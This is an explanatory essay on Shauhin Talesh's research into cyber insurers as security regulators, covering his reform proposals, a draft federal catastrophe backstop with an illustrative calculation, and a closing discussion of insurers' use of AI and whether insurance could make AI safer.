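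Research by Daniel Woods, who studies the economics of security, also supports Talesh. With Tyler Moore and Andrew Simpson, he found that cyber premiums fell between 2009 and 2019, which suggests that insurers put selling policies ahead of improving security. Woods and Moore argued in 2020 that insurers faced many obstacles to governing their customers' security. Sasha Romanosky and colleagues studied insurance policies and found that insurers seldom used discounts to encourage better behaviour. These studies strengthen Talesh's case somewhat because they use different evidence from his interviews, but they mostly describe the same soft market. Woods is also not entirely independent of Talesh, since Talesh and Cunningham thank him for his comments.

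Josephine Wolff's history *Cyberinsurance Policy* (2022) is based largely on lawsuits, policies, government records and press coverage. She shows that cyber insurance, unlike fire or flood insurance, does not cover one coherent type of threat, which may help explain why insurers have found it hard to learn which precautions work. Talesh reviewed her book for Lawfare in *Cyber Insurance and Cybersecurity Policy* (2022). In his own book, he treats the two books as complementary because Wolff explains how courts and regulators shaped the insurance, while he explains how insurers influence regulation. His book has received less outside scrutiny so far. Independent reviews are hard to find, and the four scholars quoted on its cover were endorsing it.

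The most serious challenge to his conclusion is what insurers did after most of the interviews he quotes. Ransomware claims rose sharply during the Covid-19 pandemic. According to Currat and colleagues, many insurers responded by raising premiums, capping ransomware payouts and requiring stronger security. Their demands included multi-factor authentication, software that detects intruders on individual computers, and dividing networks so that an attack can't spread easily. Talesh's interviewees had said they couldn't impose these kinds of conditions. His forms end in 2019, before this change.

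This fits his explanation better than his conclusion. If competition stops insurers from making demands, then heavy losses should make them all stricter at once, and they did. Insurers can apparently regulate in substance when market conditions allow, so "symbolic" describes a period more than the industry. The next test is whether the new requirements last, since premiums in the United States fell in 2024 for the first time and the market is softening again. Even so, Currat and colleagues report that insurers have been examining the security of their customers' suppliers more closely. Even an insurers' research body, the Geneva Association (2026), calls cyber insurance a "still under-realised" way of governing security.

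### Would better evidence show fewer breaches?

Interviews and documents are good evidence of what insurers ask for, check and reward, but much weaker evidence of how often companies are breached. Because insurers don't verify the forms and customers don't use the services, Talesh infers that insurance does little for security. That inference is safe for a service nobody uses but less safe for insurance as a whole, because a company might improve its security before applying, or after learning from a form what it lacks.

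A direct test would compare breaches at similar companies with and without cyber insurance, or at the same companies before and after an insurer imposed a requirement. It would have to account for the fact that careful companies, or companies at high risk, may be more likely to buy insurance. Insurers hold much of the necessary data but have commercial reasons to keep it private.

The figures they do publish are mildly encouraging. Currat and colleagues, citing the insurer Chubb, report that claims have become steadier or less frequent in parts of the major markets. They attribute this mostly to better security and recovery at insured companies. But claims could also have become less frequent because insurers turned away risky applicants or made customers bear more of the smaller losses. Companies may also have improved their security because ransomware frightened them, regardless of what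 their insurers required. The average cost of a claim has risen for large companies.

Talesh's purchased database couldn't settle the matter either. It contains incidents that became public, and it doesn't record what precautions the victims had taken.

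## What reforms does he propose, and what does his work say about AI?

Talesh thinks cyber insurers could still improve their customers' security if they checked it all year and priced it properly. He also wants the federal government to set clearer rules and share the losses from a catastrophic attack. His writing on artificial intelligence concerns insurers' use of it to judge customers. He doesn't appear to have written about whether insurers could make AI itself safer, though some of his findings are relevant to that question.

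Talesh sets out his proposals in the seventh chapter of his 2025 book, first for insurers, then for employers and schools, and finally for the government. The precondition for all of them is that officials stop assuming, without evidence, that insurers work as regulators.

### What insurers should do

Talesh asks insurers for four changes:

- Check customers' security throughout the policy, and not only when they apply.
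- Charge less when there is reliable evidence of good security.
- Where necessary, make applicants fix weaknesses before they can buy cover.
- Help customers reduce their risk during the policy, and consider making them use the services that come with it.

He believes this is practical because a few newer companies already do some of it. His examples are Coalition, Boxx Insurance and At-Bay, whose founders have security and technology backgrounds and whose customers are mainly small and medium-sized businesses. About once a month, At-Bay repeats the automated check it ran when it first quoted a price. If the check finds a new weakness, At-Bay's security staff contact the customer and offer to help fix it.

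At-Bay also refuses to insure a company that leaves its remote desktop ports open. These ports let employees control an office computer from elsewhere, but attackers can use them too. Attacks through open ports accounted for almost a quarter of the ransomware losses that insurers paid for in 2018 and 2019. An At-Bay expert told Talesh that his company had no such losses in those years, and that its customers made claims less than half as often as the industry's. When employees began working from home during the pandemic, some customers opened ports again. About half of them fixed the problem within a day of At-Bay's warning, and about 20 percent took a week or two. A few never fixed it, and At-Bay let them keep their policies until the end of the term.

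These results are promising, but they come from At-Bay itself. A company that won't close its ports can buy insurance elsewhere, so At-Bay's losses may be low partly because it turned such companies away. Talesh says he isn't endorsing any insurer and describes the success so far as modest. At-Bay also relies on outside scans, which many of his interviewees distrusted. But it seems to use them differently, by acting on particular faults that a customer can fix, whereas a customer given an overall security score may not know what to do.

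Competition is the bigger obstacle. Hinton (2026) reports in *Cyber Insurance Losses Rise As Prices Keep Falling, NAIC Report Shows* that American cyber insurance prices fell for an eighth straight quarter in early 2026. Claims took up 53 percent of premiums in 2025, up from 48.7 percent the year before. At-Bay's example shows that a strict insurer can survive while prices are falling, but not that the whole industry would choose to be strict.

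### What government should do

Because so many attacks exploit human error, Talesh wants governments to require cybersecurity training at work, much as they require safety training for dangerous jobs. He also suggests a separate licence for brokers who sell cyber insurance, and cybersecurity lessons for children starting in elementary school. He warns that a half-hour online video would be only symbolic. This part of the chapter has the least support, since it relies mostly on what people in the industry told him and offers little evidence that training prevents breaches.

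His proposals for federal law are stronger. He would have Congress require insurers to share anonymized data in standard terms, and have a new bureau store the data and publish statistics and advice. Almost everyone he interviewed wanted more shared data, but the largest insurers have the most data and treat it as a competitive advantage, so they are unlikely to share it voluntarily. Mandatory sharing may be his most useful proposal, because good records could show whether breaches fell after insurers imposed a particular requirement.

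He also wants a federal privacy law with baseline security standards, perhaps adjusted to a company's size, and an agency that keeps them up to date. This follows from his theory, since Congress would reduce insurers' influence by defining "reasonable" security itself.

Finally, he would make software companies liable for damage when attackers exploit flaws that the companies knew about and left unpatched. The companies could no longer escape liability by contract, though those that followed a verified standard of secure development might be protected. The case for this is good, because an insurer can press its customers to install a patch, but only the software company can write one. Insurers would also benefit, since they could try to recover some of their payouts from these companies.

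### How the federal backstop would work

The most detailed proposal is a federal backstop, a government promise to cover part of insurers' losses from a catastrophe. Cunningham and Talesh (2022) set it out in *Uncle Sam Re* as a draft law, the Catastrophic Cyberattack Resilience Act, and Talesh endorses it in the book. They feared that a single attack, for example on a large cloud provider, could bankrupt insurers by hitting so many customers at once. They based much of the draft on the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, which Congress passed after the September 11 attacks led insurers to stop covering terrorism.

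The backstop would work in four steps:

1. An attack causes damage in the United States. The Treasury secretary consults the government's cybersecurity officials and decides whether insured losses exceed $10 billion or can reasonably be expected to. If so, the secretary certifies the attack as catastrophic, and no court can review the decision.
2. Businesses claim on their cyber policies in the usual way. Only policies that explicitly cover cyber risk count.
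3. Each insurer asks the Treasury for the federal share of its losses. It certifies what it has paid and that it has met the conditions of the program.
4. The Treasury pays. It can spend up to $50 billion at first, and Congress would have to approve anything more.

Taxpayers would bear the federal share. The terrorism program requires insurers to absorb a deductible and lets the government recover its money through later surcharges on policies. Cunningham and Talesh left both out of their proposal because they doubted that many insurers could afford a deductible after such a large attack and preferred to let Congress decide about repayment at the time.

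They call the $10 billion threshold somewhat arbitrary and the $50 billion figure a wild guess. The threshold is slightly more than the $9.46 billion that Hinton gives for all American cyber premiums in 2025, so a loss of that size could well cripple insurers that sell little besides cyber coverage. The wider insurance industry is much larger, and Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, whom Cunningham and Talesh cite, thought it would take about $100 billion in covered losses to severely damage it.

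The draft also leaves out an important number, the percentage that the government would pay. Suppose it were 80 percent. That figure is invented, as are the two attacks below:

| | Attack with $9 billion of insured losses | Attack with $12 billion of insured losses |
|---|---|---|
| Government pays | Nothing | $9.6 billion |
| Insurers pay | $9 billion | $2.4 billion |

Insurers would be better off after the larger attack because the draft, read literally, makes $10 billion a trigger and not a deductible. Once losses pass $10 billion, the federal share applies to all of them. If the government paid 80 percent of only the losses above $10 billion, insurers would bear $10.4 billion of the second attack. Cunningham and Talesh offer the draft as a starting point for debate, and the trigger seems to be the part that most needs changing.

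### The conditions for insurers

Joining the program would be voluntary, but an insurer that joined would have to accept four conditions.

The first condition is that the insurer must require every cyber customer to have reasonable policies and practices for protecting its data and systems, suited to its size and the sensitivity of what it holds. Customers must look for foreseeable weaknesses, act on them and train all their employees. The second condition is that a customer must tell the government about a cyber incident within 72 hours of realizing that one may have happened. Cunningham and Talesh adapted both conditions from the proposals of the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, a body created by Congress that had recommended using insurance to improve security.

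The other two conditions concern attacks by foreign states. Insurers would have to accept the Treasury secretary's public finding on who carried out an attack, normally issued within 90 days. They would also have to stop using war exclusions to reject cyber claims. After the NotPetya malware, which most observers blame on Russia, cost the food company Mondelez more than $100 million, its insurer Zurich refused to pay because the policy excluded hostile or warlike acts by governments. Such disputes are hard to settle in court because the best evidence about the attacker is often secret. Cunningham and Talesh acknowledge that there is less need for an official finding if insurers can't use war exclusions. They also mention a concern, which one of them shares, that politicians might distort such findings.

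### Would public money make insurers careless?

The main objection to a backstop is moral hazard, which means taking less care when someone else will pay for the damage. An insurer that expects the government to cover a catastrophe has less reason to avoid insuring thousands of companies that all depend on the same cloud provider. Its customers may also take fewer precautions if cover becomes cheaper. Officials share the concern. Intelligent Insurer's *US may craft public cyber cat backstop, but wary on moral hazard* reports a senior American policymaker's view that any program would exclude routine losses and include safeguards.

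Cunningham and Talesh answer that insurers would get government money only if they made their customers more secure, so the program should reduce the risk it pays for. Insurers would still pay for ordinary breaches, which would give them a reason to prevent those. Cunningham and Talesh add that if security improves enough, the government may never have to spend the money.

This answer is only partly convincing. To receive payment, an insurer must have *required* its customers to meet the security standard, but the draft doesn't clearly make payment depend on whether they met it. An insurer could add the requirement to its contracts, collect signatures and check very little. The standard also depends on the vague word "reasonable". According to his own theory, symbolic compliance flourishes in these circumstances.

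The draft partly protects against this by requiring the Treasury to issue security guidance within a year and allowing it to audit claims and fine insurers between $250,000 and $5 million per violation. But those fines are small compared with a share of a $12 billion loss. Independent checks on a sample of customers before any attack, plus a deductible, would answer the objection better.

Talesh also reports an apparent consensus that the cyber insurance field would benefit from a backstop. The consensus is probably right, but much of his evidence for it comes from people who work in the field. Elsewhere, he warns governments not to adopt the industry's view of its own usefulness, and the same caution should apply to this claim.

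### Where the backstop stands in 2026

The United States still has no dedicated backstop for cyber losses. In June 2022 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, warned that an attack on critical infrastructure could spread to economically linked companies. The Treasury then asked for views on a federal response (Banham, 2023, *Backstopping Losses*), and Talesh and Cunningham sent comments. By 2023 the Treasury had tentatively concluded that the idea deserved further study.

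Congress has since focused on renewing the terrorism program, which expires at the end of 2027. The Senate voted on September 28, 2026 to extend it to 2034 (Hemenway, 2026, *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*). The House had passed a different bill in June, so the two chambers still had to agree on a text. Senator Elizabeth Warren supported the renewal but named cyber risk among the issues it leaves unresolved (Recamara, 2026, *Warren backs TRIA renewal but flags cyber and NBCR as unfinished business*).

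Talesh wants more than a renewal of the federal terrorism insurance program. The Treasury has said since 2016 that cyber policies can qualify for the program, but Cunningham and Talesh argue that the program excludes attacks by foreign governments, which they consider the most likely cause of a catastrophe. The Treasury has been reconsidering whether the program can handle such attacks, according to Recamara (2026), *Antares backs new affirmative cyber war cover for US critical infrastructure operators*. As that title indicates, private insurers have begun to sell some cover for cyber war.

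Outside Congress, people disagree about the need for a backstop and its design. The reinsurer Swiss Re holds that extreme cyber losses hitting many companies at once are by definition too large for the private sector (Hinton, 2026, in *Swiss Re*). Reinsurers would gain from a backstop, so this opinion is not neutral. BENS's *Public-Private Partnership Approach to a Federal Cyber-Insurance Backstop* (2024) favours a model based on Pool Re, Britain's terrorism reinsurance scheme. The model would rely mainly on private insurers and cost taxpayers nothing overall, which would answer the objection about public money more directly than Cunningham and Talesh do. Britain's government rejected a parliamentary committee's suggestion of a cyber backstop because it might harm competition, a decision Talesh calls short-sighted.

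### AI as a tool for judging customers

Talesh and Cunningham's 2021 article on the technologization of insurance ends with recommendations for what they call "algorithmic justice". They are more concerned with who benefits from the technology than with preventing algorithms from discriminating against groups of people, which is what the phrase often means. They argue that insurers' data and AI should make consumers' information safer, not just make insurers more efficient and profitable.

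The proposals in the 2025 book aim to get insurers to reduce risk as well as price it. An AI system that predicts breaches does little for the public if the insurer uses it only to set a price, but more if the insurer tells the customer about the weakness, helps to fix it and then lowers the premium. Talesh thinks these technologies are here to stay and accepts that they could become part of the solution.

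Talesh doesn't want insurers to rely on automated judgments alone. At-Bay's system decides on applications automatically unless it finds a warning sign or the risk is large. He suggests that companies like this add a step to consider each applicant's particular circumstances. He also favours combining scans with better application forms, on which a company could describe its security in detail instead of ticking boxes. These safeguards matter more if insurers adopt his other proposals, because a score would then determine a company's premium or whether it can buy cover at all. A mistaken score could be expensive in that case, whereas at present it may have little effect because insurers often ignore the scores.

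### Could insurers make AI safer?

In 2025 and 2026, writers on AI policy have argued about whether insurers could make AI developers and users more careful, and some of them treat cyber insurance as a precedent. Talesh does not seem to have taken a side. In the last chapter of the book he argues that his theory applies beyond cyber insurance, but his examples are the national association of state insurance regulators, employment practices insurance and property insurance. What follows applies his findings to AI and does not represent his opinion.

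His finding about competition probably applies to AI. If many insurers want to sell AI cover, each has a reason to ask fewer questions, as cyber insurers did in the late 2010s. His warning about deference also applies. If a law required AI companies to take "reasonable" care without defining it, insurers could define it themselves, and officials might then accept an insurance certificate as proof of safety. Past claims could be scarcer for AI than they were for cyberattacks, at least for the most serious harms.

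Other findings depend on the kind of customer he studied. Many cyber policies go to small businesses whose premiums are too low to pay for a proper inspection. The same could easily be true of a small company insuring its customer service chatbot. It is much less true of the few companies that develop the most advanced AI models, since an insurer could afford to examine each one closely. The insurer's difficulty would be expertise, because the developer would usually know far more about its models.

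Cyber insurers became stricter only after a long run of costly ransomware claims, so the same process may not work for AI either. Insurers could learn this way from frequent AI errors, such as bad advice from a chatbot, but not from a rare catastrophe, because the first large claim might come too late.
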